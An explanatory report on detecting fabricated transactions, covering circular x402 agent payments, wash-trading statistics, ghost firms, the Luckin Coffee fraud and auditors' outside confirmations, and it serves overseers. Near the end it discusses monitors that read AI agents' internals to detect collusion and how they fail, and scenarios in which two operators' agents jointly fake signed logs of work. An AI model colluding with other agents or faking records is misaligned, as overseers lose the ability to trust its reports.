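Nearly all the fictitious payments came from wallets that paid themselves, mostly the three that did so in November 2025. The rest came from four closed clusters of wallets. Their central wallets, or hubs, handled about $779,000 and sent nothing outside their clusters.

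Circular payments can inflate the total dollar value as well as the number of payments. A wallet with $100 can pay itself $100 a thousand times, and the blockchain will record $100,000 of payments. The fictitious class accounts for about a fifth of the x402 payments but more than half of their value.

### One cluster from seed money to return

The largest cluster, lnpay, is named after the web address its hub advertises under. The money started with a funder that put in $10,000 and sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. These payments total at least $13,480, so the funder must have reused money that came back or found more elsewhere.

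The 337 wallets then made 31,551,433 payments to the hub, averaging about 1.3 cents each, and none to an outside seller. These payments made the hub appear to have hundreds of customers and tens of millions of sales.

The customers were spending money that had come from the same group of wallets. Those wallets had received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from one another. The hub took in $415,765, more than 41 times the original $10,000, and sent $408,848 (98.34%) back to the funder.

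Ling and colleagues still classify lnpay's payments as internal rather than fictitious, because the remaining $6,917 left the cluster. Such a strict definition makes the fictitious class hard to dispute, but an operator can avoid it by sending a cent to someone outside the cluster.

For clusters like this one, Ling and colleagues calculate an inflation factor, the total number of payments divided by the number that reach an outsider. A cluster called ainalyst made 8,884,277 payments, of which 1,139 reached an outsider, so its factor is about 7,800. The three-firm loop's factor is infinite because none of its payments leave the loop. A business that mostly pays outsiders has a factor close to 1.

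### How much of it could be independent

Subtracting the fictitious class from the $44.1 million leaves $20,258,746, which Ling and colleagues treat as the most that could be genuine independent activity. This maximum counts every internal payment as genuine. Excluding internal payments lowers it to $12.8 million.

The lower figure, $187,861, is the part of the unattributed money that went to a service listed in the main public catalogue of x402 sellers. The rest went to recipients not listed there, which might be private services or other wallets of the same operators.

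The upper figure is more than a hundred times the lower one, and real sales could be below even the lower one. An operator could list a service in the catalogue and buy from it with wallets that nobody has linked to the service. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between payer and seller doesn't prove they are unrelated. The $187,861 is better read as the amount with the best evidence of a real sale, though that evidence doesn't prove that anyone delivered anything.

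The result for payment counts is firmer. Fictitious and internal payments together make up 84.98% of the total. Some smaller clusters are linked only by a shared funder, which could be a custodian. Even if all those clusters were independent, the share would be 72.38%. If lnpay alone were removed, it would be 61.90%.

### What the headline count measures

Ling and colleagues estimate that the gas for all 136.7 million payments cost $355,583, or about a quarter of a cent per payment, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000. A second estimate, from a larger sample spread over the whole period, is $142,996 and may well be closer to the true cost. The facilitators paid for the gas.

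An operator therefore needs only some starting capital and gets most of it back. If the $6,917 that left lnpay was a cost to its operator, each payment cost about 0.02 cents. Public websites rank services by how many payments they have completed, so even a small reward for a high ranking could make the payments worthwhile.

On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000. The fall would fit with operators having made many of the payments only because they were free. But several large fleets were shutting down in the same month, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

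The number of paying wallets also fits poorly with growing adoption of x402. It fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 118,764 in November and 46,791 in December, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 541 and then 920. A reader who saw only the total number of payments would have missed this and concluded that agents were taking up x402 quickly.

Supply looks just as thin. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they shared only 811 recipient addresses, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them.

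To estimate how many people use such a protocol, it is therefore better to measure how much money reached sellers outside the payer's group than to count payments. This estimate is less precise, as the wide bounds show, but it is much harder to inflate for free.

### What the trace can't settle

Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent. The blockchain would record the same transfers whether an operator sent millions of payments to itself to climb a ranking or to test its software under heavy load.

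They also don't claim that one person controls every cluster, since the shared funder may be a custodian. They therefore treat money returning to the funder as stronger evidence than the shared funding. A normal sale gives the seller no reason to send the proceeds back to whoever funded the buyers.

The operators may still have real customers off the blockchain. Suppose a company's customers pay by card, and each request triggers a small transfer from one of the company's wallets to another. The requests are genuine, but the transfers are the company's own bookkeeping, not sales between independent parties. An overseer who finds a closed loop can reject it as evidence of independent trade, but would need other records before concluding that the business is a sham.

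An operator that funds its wallets through a large exchange can also use the exchange to hide the money's return. Its hub sends the money it receives to the exchange, and the operator withdraws it to a new address. The public trace then ends at the exchange, as it did for some of the Polymarket wallets, and the payments may be classed as unattributed.

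## Testing the numbers and timing for signs of fabrication

An investigator who can't follow the money past an exchange can still examine the amounts and times of the transactions. Genuine amounts come from many separate decisions. Someone inventing thousands of amounts usually needs a program, and its numbers may follow a different overall pattern. If two parties' records match, testing one set of amounts tests both. But these tests need many transactions, so they can't show whether a single $10,000 invoice is real.

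### First digits

In many natural collections of numbers, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

About 30.1% of the numbers should start with 1, 17.6% with 2, and only 4.6% with 9, because many quantities grow by percentages. Suppose a builder's monthly spending on boards starts at $1,000 and grows by 10% a year. It takes about 7.3 years to reach $2,000, and the first digit is 1 until then. Getting from $9,000 to $10,000 takes only 1.1 years. The first digit is 1 for about 30% of the 24 years it takes to go from $1,000 to $10,000.

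A program that picks amounts at random between $1,000 and $9,999 makes every first digit equally likely. Of 1,000 invoices invented this way, about 111 would start with 1, compared with the 301 predicted by Benford's law, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. With only ten invoices, the expected counts would be about one and three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Honest records can fail this test too. If the timber merchant mostly sells single pallets at $250, most of its invoices will start with 2. The test works best on amounts that range from very small to very large, with no standard price.

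### Round sizes and large trades

People tend to choose round amounts when they trade. A trader is more likely to buy 0.5 bitcoin than 0.4873, so a chart of genuine trade sizes has peaks at round values. A program that splits a target volume into random pieces doesn't produce these peaks.

In Ecuador, by contrast, ghost invoices were exact multiples of $500 more often than ordinary ones. Ordinary invoices there mostly reflected real quantities and prices, while a person probably made up the ghost amounts. On an exchange, people choose many of the real trade sizes, and programs generate the false ones. An investigator therefore needs to know how honest amounts arise in a market before treating round numbers as evidence for or against fabrication.

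Investigators can also test the sizes of the largest trades. In ordinary financial markets, the share of trades larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, with α between 1 and 2. If α is 1.5 and 10,000 trades exceed 1 bitcoin, about 3,500 should exceed 2 bitcoins and about 316 should exceed 10. A wash trader who keeps every order small to avoid attention will produce too few large trades.

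### What the tests found on 29 exchanges

In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) ran these three tests on about 448 million trades that 29 exchanges reported in four cryptocurrencies between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a New York licence with strict rules on record-keeping and customer identity. The researchers call the other 26 unregulated and divide them by web traffic into 10 popular and 16 less popular exchanges.

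One test for round sizes compares the number of trades at each round size with the number at the most common unrounded size nearby. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, while the most common unrounded size in that range made up 2.5%.

| | Licensed (3) | Popular, unregulated (10) | Less popular, unregulated (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
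| First digits broke Benford's law in at least one currency | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| No peaks at round sizes in any currency | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Large trades did not follow the expected pattern | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Average share of all tests failed | 0% | 20.6% | 61.8% |

*Share of exchanges in each group, except in the last row, from Cong and colleagues' results.*

An honest exchange that undergoes twelve independent tests, each of which wrongly fails honest data 5% of the time, has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Cong and colleagues therefore also combined the three tests for each exchange and currency. Each test gives a p-value, the chance that honest data would look at least that unusual. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p for the three tests and rejects the data if the total exceeds 12.59. Three p-values of 0.10 give 13.8, so data that pass each test separately at the 5% level can still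 fail the combined test. The licensed exchanges passed the combined test, while 75% of the less popular unregulated ones failed it.

Passing the test means only that the data are close to the expected pattern. On one licensed exchange, 32.75% of bitcoin trade sizes started with 1, which Cong and colleagues accept as consistent with the 30.1% predicted by Benford's law. In a sample of a million trades, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. Some tolerance is sensible because honest trades don't follow the law exactly, but it also allows a modest amount of wash trading to pass the test.

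### From failed tests to a volume of fake trades

Cong and colleagues estimated the fake volume from the ratio of round to unrounded trades on licensed exchanges, where round trades made up about 30% of trading. Suppose an unregulated exchange reports $100 million of trading, of which $6 million is in round sizes. At the licensed exchanges' ratio, $6 million of round trades should come with about $14 million of unrounded ones. The remaining $80 million counts as wash trading. The actual calculation applies the same idea using a regression on weekly volumes.

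By this method, 77.5% of the volume on the unregulated exchanges was fake. The average was 53.4% on the popular exchanges and 81.7% on the less popular ones. When the researchers used two licensed exchanges to predict the third, the method estimated less than 5% wash trading, so it doesn't greatly overestimate fake volume among similar exchanges.

The method's weak point is its assumption that honest customers of unregulated exchanges use trading programs about as much as customers of licensed ones. If the honest customers use them more, the method counts their unrounded trades as fake, and Cong and colleagues concede that their figures would then be closer to upper bounds. They reply that trading programs tend to work the same way on every exchange, and that on half of the less popular exchanges the unrounded trades themselves broke Benford's law.

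A second estimate, based only on first digits, put the fake share on unregulated exchanges at 16.3%. Cong and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because the method misses fake trades whose first digits fit the usual pattern. On the large exchanges Binance, Huobi and OKEx, the methods disagreed widely. First digits followed Benford's law in every currency, and each exchange failed only one or two tests, but the ratio method estimated that on average more than half of their volume was fake. These exchanges may have had skilful wash traders or an unusual number of honest programs, and the trade data don't show which. The evidence that many unregulated exchanges reported false volume is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 77.5% estimate.

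### Checking the tests against leaked accounts

*Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading* (Aloosh and Li, 2023) uses internal records that hackers leaked from Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange. Unlike the data Cong and colleagues had, these records list the account on each side of every trade. Between June 2011 and May 2013, the same account was on both sides of 115,275 trades, or 2.1% of the total. This is a lower bound on wash trading, since one person could trade between several accounts.

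Aloosh and Li applied the tests separately to these self-trades and to all other trades. A good test should flag only the self-trades as abnormal.

| Test | Self-trades | Other trades |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from Benford's law (above 15.5 is significant) | 69.7 | 7.9 |
| Comparisons with significant peaks at round sizes | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Two estimates of the exponent for large trades (1 to 2 expected) | 1.88 and 1.58 | 2.67 and 2.05 |
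| Distance of trade counts from their usual bell-shaped pattern, on a log scale | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Sudden shifts in log trading volume per month | 7.3 | 0 |

*From Aloosh and Li's results.*

The round-size test worked only after an adjustment. When Aloosh and Li applied it exactly as Cong and colleagues had defined it, round sizes were less common than unrounded ones in both groups. Bitcoin's price had ranged from about $1 to $400 during the period, and trade sizes varied widely. A tenth of a bitcoin is a round step for someone buying one bitcoin but not for someone buying 300. When they chose steps to suit the size of the trade, the test separated the groups well.

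The test of large trades gave the opposite of the expected result, and Aloosh and Li advise against relying on it. But they may have compared the wrong exponent with the expected range of 1 to 2. That range applies to the exponent for the share of trades larger than x. The formula that both studies print estimates how quickly the number of trades at about size x falls, and that exponent is higher by 1. If Aloosh and Li didn't subtract 1, the corrected exponents are 1.67 and 1.05 for the other trades, inside the range, and 0.88 and 0.58 for the self-trades, outside it, so the test would have worked. The exponents in the earlier study may have the same problem, so an investigator shouldn't give this test much weight either way.

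The last two rows also need to be read with some caution. Aloosh and Li measured activity in ten-minute windows, which contained on average only about one self-trade each, compared with about 54 other trades. A series with so few trades will look irregular even if nothing is wrong with it.

An investigator's task is harder than telling apart two groups that have already been sorted. If 2% of an exchange's trades are fake and their first digits are evenly spread, the share of trades starting with 1 falls only from 30.1% to 29.7%. That 0.4-point drop is much smaller than the gap on the licensed exchange that passed. If 70% are fake, the share falls to 16.8%, which is easy to detect. A first-digit test can therefore expose an exchange where most trades are fake, but it will usually miss a few wash traders on an honest one.

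Aloosh and Li stress that the tests describe groups of trades and can't label any single trade as false. Self-trades were small (the median was 0.01 bitcoin, compared with 0.62 for other trades) and inflated the number of trades. Aloosh and Li used these two patterns to build an index that narrows the search. For each ten-minute window, the index counts how many windows over a day of earlier trading had both fewer trades and a larger median trade size. A high count suggests a burst of small trades. The index predicted which windows contained self-trades about as well as the more complicated tests did, so a regulator could use it to decide which periods to investigate first.

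### Learning from frauds already caught

Tax offices can use software to find the warning signs. Mittal, Reich and Mahajan (2018), in *Who's bogus?*, trained a classifier on VAT returns from Delhi to find ghost firms, known locally as bogus firms. Each firm files several returns, so the classifier has to combine them into a single prediction of whether the firm is bogus.

The main difficulty is that the tax office has labels for only some of the frauds. The firms it caught are bogus, but any other firm could be honest or not yet caught. Suppose 500 of 10,000 firms are bogus and inspectors have caught 100 of them. A program that learns to tell those 100 from the rest will treat the other 400 bogus firms as honest. It may also learn which kinds of firms inspectors tend to visit. If they only ever visited metal traders, a bogus software firm will look safe.

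One-sided labels also make the program hard to grade. Suppose it flags 400 firms, of which 300 are bogus but inspectors have caught only 60. If the tax office counts only the known cases, the program appears to be right 15% of the time, although the true figure is 75%. Only new inspections can reveal the difference. Reich (2019) expected at least 75% of the program's top 400 firms to be bogus, and suggested inspecting firms across the range of scores. Visits to firms with low scores would help the tax office estimate roughly how many frauds the program misses.

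To estimate the program's value, Mittal and colleagues gave it only what the tax office had known at an earlier date, then calculated how much revenue the office would have recovered by acting on its advice. Their estimate was $40 million.

*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a later field trial in which the program also predicted bogus firms well in real inspections. But the inspections it recommended did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations the tax office cancelled or the tax it recovered. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias and to the difficulty of fitting the program into the department's procedures. A tax office using such a program therefore has to measure how much fraud the inspections stop as well as how often the program is right.

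### Regular timing

Invented transactions can also have suspicious timing. People sleep, so their activity rises and falls over the day, while a script can run at the same rate all night. Ling and colleagues measured this daily rhythm for x402 payers with at least 50 payments. Their score is 0 for a payer who is equally active at every hour and rises as payments concentrate in one part of the day.

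The median score was 0.08 for payers in the fictitious class, 0.12 for payers in operators' clusters, and 0.79 for customers of publicly listed services with no known link to an operator. A randomly chosen customer from the last group has a stronger rhythm than a randomly chosen fictitious payer about 85% of the time, and a stronger rhythm than a randomly chosen payer in the clusters 78% of the time.

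The score has to describe individual payers, because a service with customers in many time zones can look equally busy at every hour even if each customer sleeps at night. Nobody has verified that the listed services' customers are genuine, so the comparison shows that the groups behave differently but not how often a flat rhythm means fraud. Some payers in the clusters had a strong daily rhythm, and Ling and colleagues think real human demand may drive part of that traffic.

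The operators kept using their wallets for weeks or months. Only about 2% of the fictitious and cluster payers were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. Another plausible rule, to look for wallets that are used once and thrown away, would therefore have flagged mostly other people.

Coordination between accounts is often stronger evidence than the timing of any one account's activity. The three wallets behind most of the self-payments stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November 2025. Among the accounts that relayed payments to the blockchain, nine each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of the total. Separate competitors would be unlikely to have such equal shares, and Ling and colleagues conclude that one company was dividing its work among its own accounts. The equal shares are strong evidence of common control, but dividing work this way is normal and isn't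 evidence that the payments were fabricated.

### Why honest agents fail the same tests

Suppose an AI agent buys weather data for a farm at $0.003 per request, once every ten minutes. Every payment starts with 3, so the payments fail a Benford's law test. They are all the same size, so the tests of round sizes and large trades are no use. The agent also pays at night. An operator who wants to fake a customer for the weather service can produce payments that look the same.

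Ling and colleagues argue that most of the established tests work poorly in this setting. The tests assume that honest traders behave like people or varied investors, but honest agents are automated and often pay the same fixed price repeatedly. Accounts can also share a funding source for innocent reasons, such as using the same custodian. Most x402 payments are plain transfers with no bids, offers or market price to compare with, so an investigator can't use tests that need an order book.

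Timing is still weak evidence of fabrication. Real needs usually vary, so a wallet that pays at perfectly even intervals for months deserves a closer look. But an honest agent on a schedule also pays at even intervals, and Ling and colleagues don't treat them as decisive. Similarly, a strong daily rhythm may be better evidence that people are behind the requests than that the requests are genuine, because an agent working through the night for a real customer would have a flat rhythm.

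### A model of suspicious payers without known answers

Tracing the money did not link 457,400 x402 payers to any known cluster, so Ling and colleagues tried to judge them by their behaviour. Seven people each reviewed summaries of 500 payers and labelled them as genuine, manufactured or ambiguous. A clear majority agreed on 438 payers, of whom 280 looked manufactured and 158 genuine. The researchers then trained three kinds of model on nine features, such as the number of payments, their average size and the number of active days. By majority vote, the models classified 87.82% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones.

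Nobody knows how many of those payers are manufactured, and Ling and colleagues keep the figure out of their main results. The reviewers judged payers from much the same information that the models used. If the reviewers assumed that machine-like behaviour was fake, the models learned that assumption and would apply it to honest agents. The models' agreement is also weak evidence, because all three learned from the same labels and features.

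The published scores give further reason for doubt. They imply that the individual models flagged roughly 19% to 27% of the payers that the reviewers considered genuine. The models also flagged only about 84% to 85% of those the reviewers considered manufactured. At those rates, they would flag about 85% of payers even if every one were manufactured, but they flagged 87.82%. Voting among the models might explain part of the difference. The unattributed payers also probably differ from the labelled sample, so its error rates may not apply to them.

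Ling and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87.73% to 87.92%. The interval is narrow because there are so many payers, and it doesn't allow for mistakes in the labels. The figure is also based on payers, not on payments or money. An overseer could use the model to choose which payers to investigate, but a flag is poor grounds for rejecting a payment.

### Monitors that look inside the agents

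If an agent's payments reveal so little, an overseer with access to the model could look at its internal activity instead. Researchers have built monitors to detect collusion this way, and some scored nearly perfectly in tests where every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published monitors could barely tell these agents from the colluders, which suggests that the monitors had mostly learned to recognise the instruction.

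When Mohsin and Rahman trained a monitor on agents that could choose freely, they did find signs of the agents' own decisions, but this monitor was much less reliable. Anyone using such a monitor should therefore test it on agents that were told to collude and refused, and on agents that collude without being told to. The agents in the peer-verification game are in the second group, because they were told to follow the rule.

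## Comparing the records with evidence the parties do not control

An overseer can check whether a delivery or job took place by asking someone outside the transaction, because a real sale usually involves more people than the buyer and seller. When the timber merchant sends 40 pallets to the builder, a sawmill has supplied the boards, a haulier drives them, and a weighbridge operator may print the weight of the lorry. Each of these businesses keeps an outside record, meaning a record of the same event kept by someone the suspected colluders do not control.

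To invent the delivery and pass a check of all three records, the merchant and builder would have to deceive, bribe or impersonate the sawmill, the haulier and the weighbridge operator. Each additional person costs money and might talk. But the records are independent evidence only if their keepers learned of the delivery independently. If the haulier's office fills in its delivery note from the merchant's email, the note adds no evidence beyond the merchant's own claim.

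### How Luckin Coffee invented its sales

In 2019 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee recorded millions of orders that nobody had placed, and outsiders with video cameras produced some of the best evidence against it. Luckin had opened its first store in October 2017 and listed its shares in New York in May 2019. *Luckin Coffee Accounting Fraud Series* (Vagle, Stapleton and Taylor, 2021) describes the pressure the company was under. In early 2019 it sold a cup for an average of 9.02 yuan, but running the stores cost 13.26 yuan per cup. Management had told investors that the stores could make a profit by the third quarter.

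Luckin sold coupons that customers could redeem for drinks. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged three schemes, according to Restaurant Business' *Luckin Coffee agrees to $180M SEC fine to settle fraud allegations*. In the first, employees, relatives and others moved money into payment accounts and bought coupons with it. In the second, four corporate accounts did the same. In the third, which produced most of the fake orders, shell companies signed sham agreements to buy coupons, supposedly to resell them to individuals. Luckin then recorded orders against the coupons, as if customers had redeemed them, and counted the money as revenue.

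Vagle and colleagues report that Luckin repaid the coupon buyers through payments for raw materials and marketing, so the money moved in a closed loop like those on the blockchain. A committee of Luckin's board put the false revenue for 2019 at 2.12 billion yuan and the false costs at 1.34 billion, according to Luckin Coffee's *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation* (2020). The scheme therefore improved Luckin's reported result by 0.78 billion yuan.

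Most of the records an inspector might have compared would have agreed. The shell companies had contracts and had made payments. Luckin had even paid tax on invented sales, according to a Caixin report cited by That's in *Luckin Boss May Face Criminal Charges for Fraud, Sources Say*. The SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020) alleges that employees also created a fake operations database and altered accounting and bank records.

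### Counting customers at the counter

On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, a short seller (an investor that bets on share prices falling), published *Luckin Coffee* (2020), an anonymous report it had received. For the report, 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time workers filmed Luckin stores from opening to closing. They counted the customers who collected drinks and the paper bags that couriers took away. The report excluded any day with more than ten minutes of video missing, which left 981 days of footage from 620 stores.

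The average store handled 251.2 orders on a weekday and 199.4 on a weekend day. Some stores closed for part of the weekend, so the average store opened on 1.79 weekend days:

(5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) / 7 ≈ 230 orders per day.

The 25,843 receipts collected from 10,119 customers averaged 1.14 items per order. Multiplying the number of orders by that average gives about 263 items per store per day. Luckin had reported 444 for the third quarter, and its forecast for the fourth implied about 495. The receipts also showed that Luckin had overstated its average price by at least 12.3%.

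Forging contracts and databases couldn't change how many people the workers saw. By the report's figures, the gap in the fourth quarter was about 232 items a day at each of roughly 4,100 stores. To hide it from the cameras, Luckin would have needed more than 800,000 extra pick-ups a day.

Estimating orders from Luckin's pick-up numbers would have been easier, but it would have misled the investigators because Luckin generated the numbers, even though customers could read them. The app gave each order a three-digit number, and within a store the numbers rose by one per order. Anyone could estimate a store's daily orders by placing one order in the morning and another at night, then subtracting. But the report reproduces a notice to store managers that the numbers would skip at random from 23 November 2019. On 151 store-days with both a pick-up-number estimate and a count by workers, the estimate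 was higher by an average of 106 orders a day.

The count had weaknesses. It came from anonymous authors who may have stood to gain from a fall in Luckin's share price. Nearly half of the attempted recordings failed, some because staff asked the workers to leave. The sample also contained too many older stores, although this probably favored Luckin if older stores were busier.

Luckin denied all the allegations on 3 February. Even another short seller, Citron Research, defended the company (Ding, 2020, *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations*), and the share price recovered by mid-February. The SEC says the misconduct came to light during the annual external audit. Luckin disclosed it on 2 April, and the shares fell by 76%.

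Luckin's corrected accounts allow a rough check of the count. According to Vagle and colleagues, they show that the company inflated its third-quarter revenue by 83%. The anonymous report found that Luckin overstated the number of items by 69% and their price by 12.3%, which together imply that revenue was inflated by about 90%. The two figures are close, considering that the workers filmed mostly in the following quarter. The SEC's figure for the third quarter is 45%, apparently because it divides the false revenue by the reported total instead of the true one (83/183 is about 45%).

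The SEC alleged that Luckin had invented more than $300 million of sales, and Luckin agreed to a $180 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Xinhua's *China to punish Luckin Coffee for financial fraud, false publicity* (2020) reports that China's finance ministry also put the invented sales at 2.12 billion yuan, or 41.16% of the revenue Luckin had disclosed for April to December.

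### How auditors ask an outsider

Auditors often rely on confirmations from customers and banks but rarely film shops. In the United States, the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies, sets the rules for these confirmations in *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

The auditor, not the company, must choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. The auditor must make sure that each request goes to the right address and to someone who knows about the transaction. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021), an Australian standard that conforms with the international standard ISA 505, makes the auditor responsible for selecting the confirming party and checking that the request is properly addressed. According to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, this includes testing the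 validity of some or all of the addresses before sending any requests. In the HPS case, the borrower had supplied the addresses.

The request can state the amount and ask whether it is right, or leave the amount blank for the customer to fill in. The PCAOB notes that a blank form may produce better evidence but fewer replies. The Ecuadorian firms that copied the tax authority's figure are a good reason to prefer the blank form.

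When a reply arrives, the auditor has to consider whether someone intercepted or altered it. Warning signs include a reply that comes from an address other than the one on the request, has no signature, or doesn't include a copy of the original request. If the auditor uses an electronic service to carry the messages, the company must not be able to override that service's controls.

The US standard requires evidence from the bank for cash that the bank holds. The auditor can get a confirmation or look directly at the bank's records, for example through the "read-only" access described in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*. A statement forwarded by the company doesn't meet this requirement, and neither would a trustee's letter like those in the Wirecard case. The standard is more flexible for money that customers owe the company. If experience suggests that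 customers won't reply and direct access isn't feasible, the auditor can examine documents the company has received from outsiders, such as a carrier's shipping papers.

If the customer doesn't reply, the auditor must follow up. A reply sent to the company by mistake doesn't count until the customer sends it again to the auditor, and an answer given only by telephone counts as no reply. The auditor then turns to other evidence, such as shipping documents or later payments that match the invoices. The auditor needs to trace those payments too, as the HPS case suggests.

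These rules protect mainly against forged and intercepted replies. They would have been less effective against Luckin's shell companies, which could have truthfully confirmed that they had signed contracts and paid for coupons. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider whether a customer has a motive to give a false answer. At Luckin, that would have meant finding out who controlled the coupon buyers or checking whether the coupons had been exchanged for coffee.

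### Comparing records across a border

Customs offices can provide outside records for a whole trade. When goods travel from Hong Kong to mainland China, Hong Kong records an export and China records an import. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared these records product by product in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). The Chinese importer owed tariffs and VAT on the declared value, while the Hong Kong exporter had much less reason to lie.

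Suppose Hong Kong records $1 million of exports of a product to China and China records $700,000 of imports. The $300,000 gap could come from tax evasion, goods still in transit or differences in classification. Fisman and Wei therefore tested whether the gap grew with the tax rate, since there is little reason to expect innocent errors to do so. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion. The gap also tended to be smaller when similar products were highly taxed, which suggests that importers were declaring some goods as similar ones with a lower tax.

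The method measures evasion across many shipments, so it can't prove that a particular importer evaded. It also depends on the export record being accurate. If the traders show both customs offices the same false invoice, the records agree and the gap disappears. An exporter that can reclaim VAT may overstate its exports or invent them, and then a gap no longer shows which side lied. If one customs office fills in missing entries from the other's data, the two records are no longer independent.

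### Outside records of what agents did

AI agents leave traces with the companies whose services they use. Whether a trace counts as an outside record depends on who runs the service.

| Record | What it can contradict | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server's log | A request that never reached the server | One of the two operators may run the server |
| Cloud provider's meter | More work than the rented machines did | Other machines may have done the work, and dummy requests also count |
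| Payment processor's record | A payment that nobody made, or that someone refunded | A real payment may be for no work |
| Proof of delivery | A file or parcel that never arrived | The file may be empty, and the recipient may be in on the scheme |

The retailer's agent from the earlier example paid a data firm's agent $200 to clean a customer list. The payment processor can confirm the payment. A storage company that both sides use could confirm that a file was transferred and how large it was. The overseer would have to compare the file with the original to learn whether anyone had cleaned the list.

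An overseer can also create an outside record by using the service. In their study of x402, Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts that the main public catalogue of x402 sellers listed as taking payment on the blockchain Base. An active seller should have replied with a bill. Only 474 did, while 331 replied without one and 105 didn't reply. They tried only one address per host, once, so some working services may have failed the test. A bill wouldn't prove past sales, but a seller that claims thousands of sales a day should be able to quote a price.

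### Ten thousand requests and a meter reading of 300

Suppose agent A buys short company profiles from agent B at 2 cents each. Both agents' activity logs list 10,000 requests on 3 March, with the same times and fingerprints, and A has paid B $200. B's service runs on machines rented from a cloud host that neither operator controls. The overseer asks the host how many requests B's service received that day, and the host's meter shows 300.

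An investigator would need to rule out several innocent explanations before accusing anyone. One is that each metered request carried about 33 profiles. But if each profile is 50 kilobytes, 10,000 of them come to 500 megabytes however B groups them into requests, and the host metered only 15 megabytes, exactly enough for 300 profiles.

Another possibility is a cache, a service that stores earlier answers and delivers them without contacting the host again. The logs list 10,000 different companies, so the cache would have had to collect their profiles on earlier days, and the overseer can look for that traffic in the earlier readings. B may also rent machines from a second host, which would have a meter too. Finally, the host may end its day at a different hour, so the overseer should check the readings for 2 and 4 March.

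If none of these explains the gap, at least 9,700 of the requests have no support outside the two logs, and the overseer has good reason to believe that B never served them. The other 300 aren't proven either, because the meter doesn't identify customers and some of those requests may have come from someone other than A.

A count of 10,000 requests would have been much weaker evidence that the records were true. If the host charges $1 per million requests and 10 cents per gigabyte, the operators could have faked that count by spending about 6 cents on requests for meaningless files. Luckin would have needed hundreds of thousands of people a day to fool the cameras. An overseer who can choose between outside records should therefore prefer one that would be expensive to fake. If B claims to write each profile with a language model that costs a cent per profile, the model provider should have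 billed it $100, and that bill is better evidence than the count of requests.

### What signatures, timestamps and ledgers establish

Operators may respond to the meter reading by saying that both logs are signed and tamper-proof. Even if this is true, it only means that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. The entries about what B did on 3 March could still have been false when they were written.

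A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed exactly this text. If anyone changes a character afterwards, the signature no longer matches the text. The signature doesn't establish when the signer wrote the text, because the signer can type any date.

An operator can use a timestamping service to prove that a record existed by a certain time. The operator sends the service the record's fingerprint, and the service signs the fingerprint together with the current time. The operator then can't write the record in April and date it to March, but can still write a false record in March and have it timestamped then.

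An append-only log protects the order and completeness of what has already gone in. It calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the function that produces fingerprints. Changing entry 5 changes its fingerprint and every later one. If an outsider holds the last fingerprint from 3 March, the operator can't alter, remove or insert anything before it without the outsider being able to tell. If no outsider holds one, the operator can recalculate the whole chain. And the log offers no protection against leaving an event out in the first place.

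A shared ledger, such as a blockchain, gives many parties the same copy, so one operator can't quietly rewrite it. It can also prove that a payment took place if the payment consists of moving a digital token on the ledger, because the entry is the transfer itself. All the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues classed as fictitious were real transfers with valid signatures. But the request for a service and the seller's answer happen off the ledger, so the ledger can't show whether the seller supplied anything.

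In the metering example, the two operators could sign all 10,000 entries, have them timestamped that evening and put them on a shared ledger. Every check would succeed, because the operators did write those entries on 3 March and never changed them, and none of these methods measures what B's machines did.

Fingerprints are still useful to the overseer because they fix the contents of the logs. Operators who later learn about the meter can't cut the logs to 300 requests or rewrite them to describe a cache. The overseer should therefore obtain the last fingerprint before revealing which outside record it will use.

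Signatures are also a good defence against forged outside records. If a bank signs its statements, an employee who changes a balance invalidates the signature, and a colleague who checks it will notice. Similarly, the signed tool outputs that Luo and colleagues suggest could help honest agents check each other, as Cahyono's agents did once complete logs could reach them. If both operators want the false record, an outsider that observed the event has to sign the record of it.

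### Costs, privacy and gaps

Counting Luckin's customers took 1,510 people, which made sense for a company worth billions of dollars but wouldn't for $200 of company profiles. An overseer can reduce the work by checking a random sample. If 9,700 of 10,000 requests are false, a sample of three will almost certainly include a false one. If only 1% are false, the overseer needs to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The overseer, not the operators, should choose the sample, and only once the logs can no longer be changed. Otherwise the operators can carry out the selected jobs and invent the rest.

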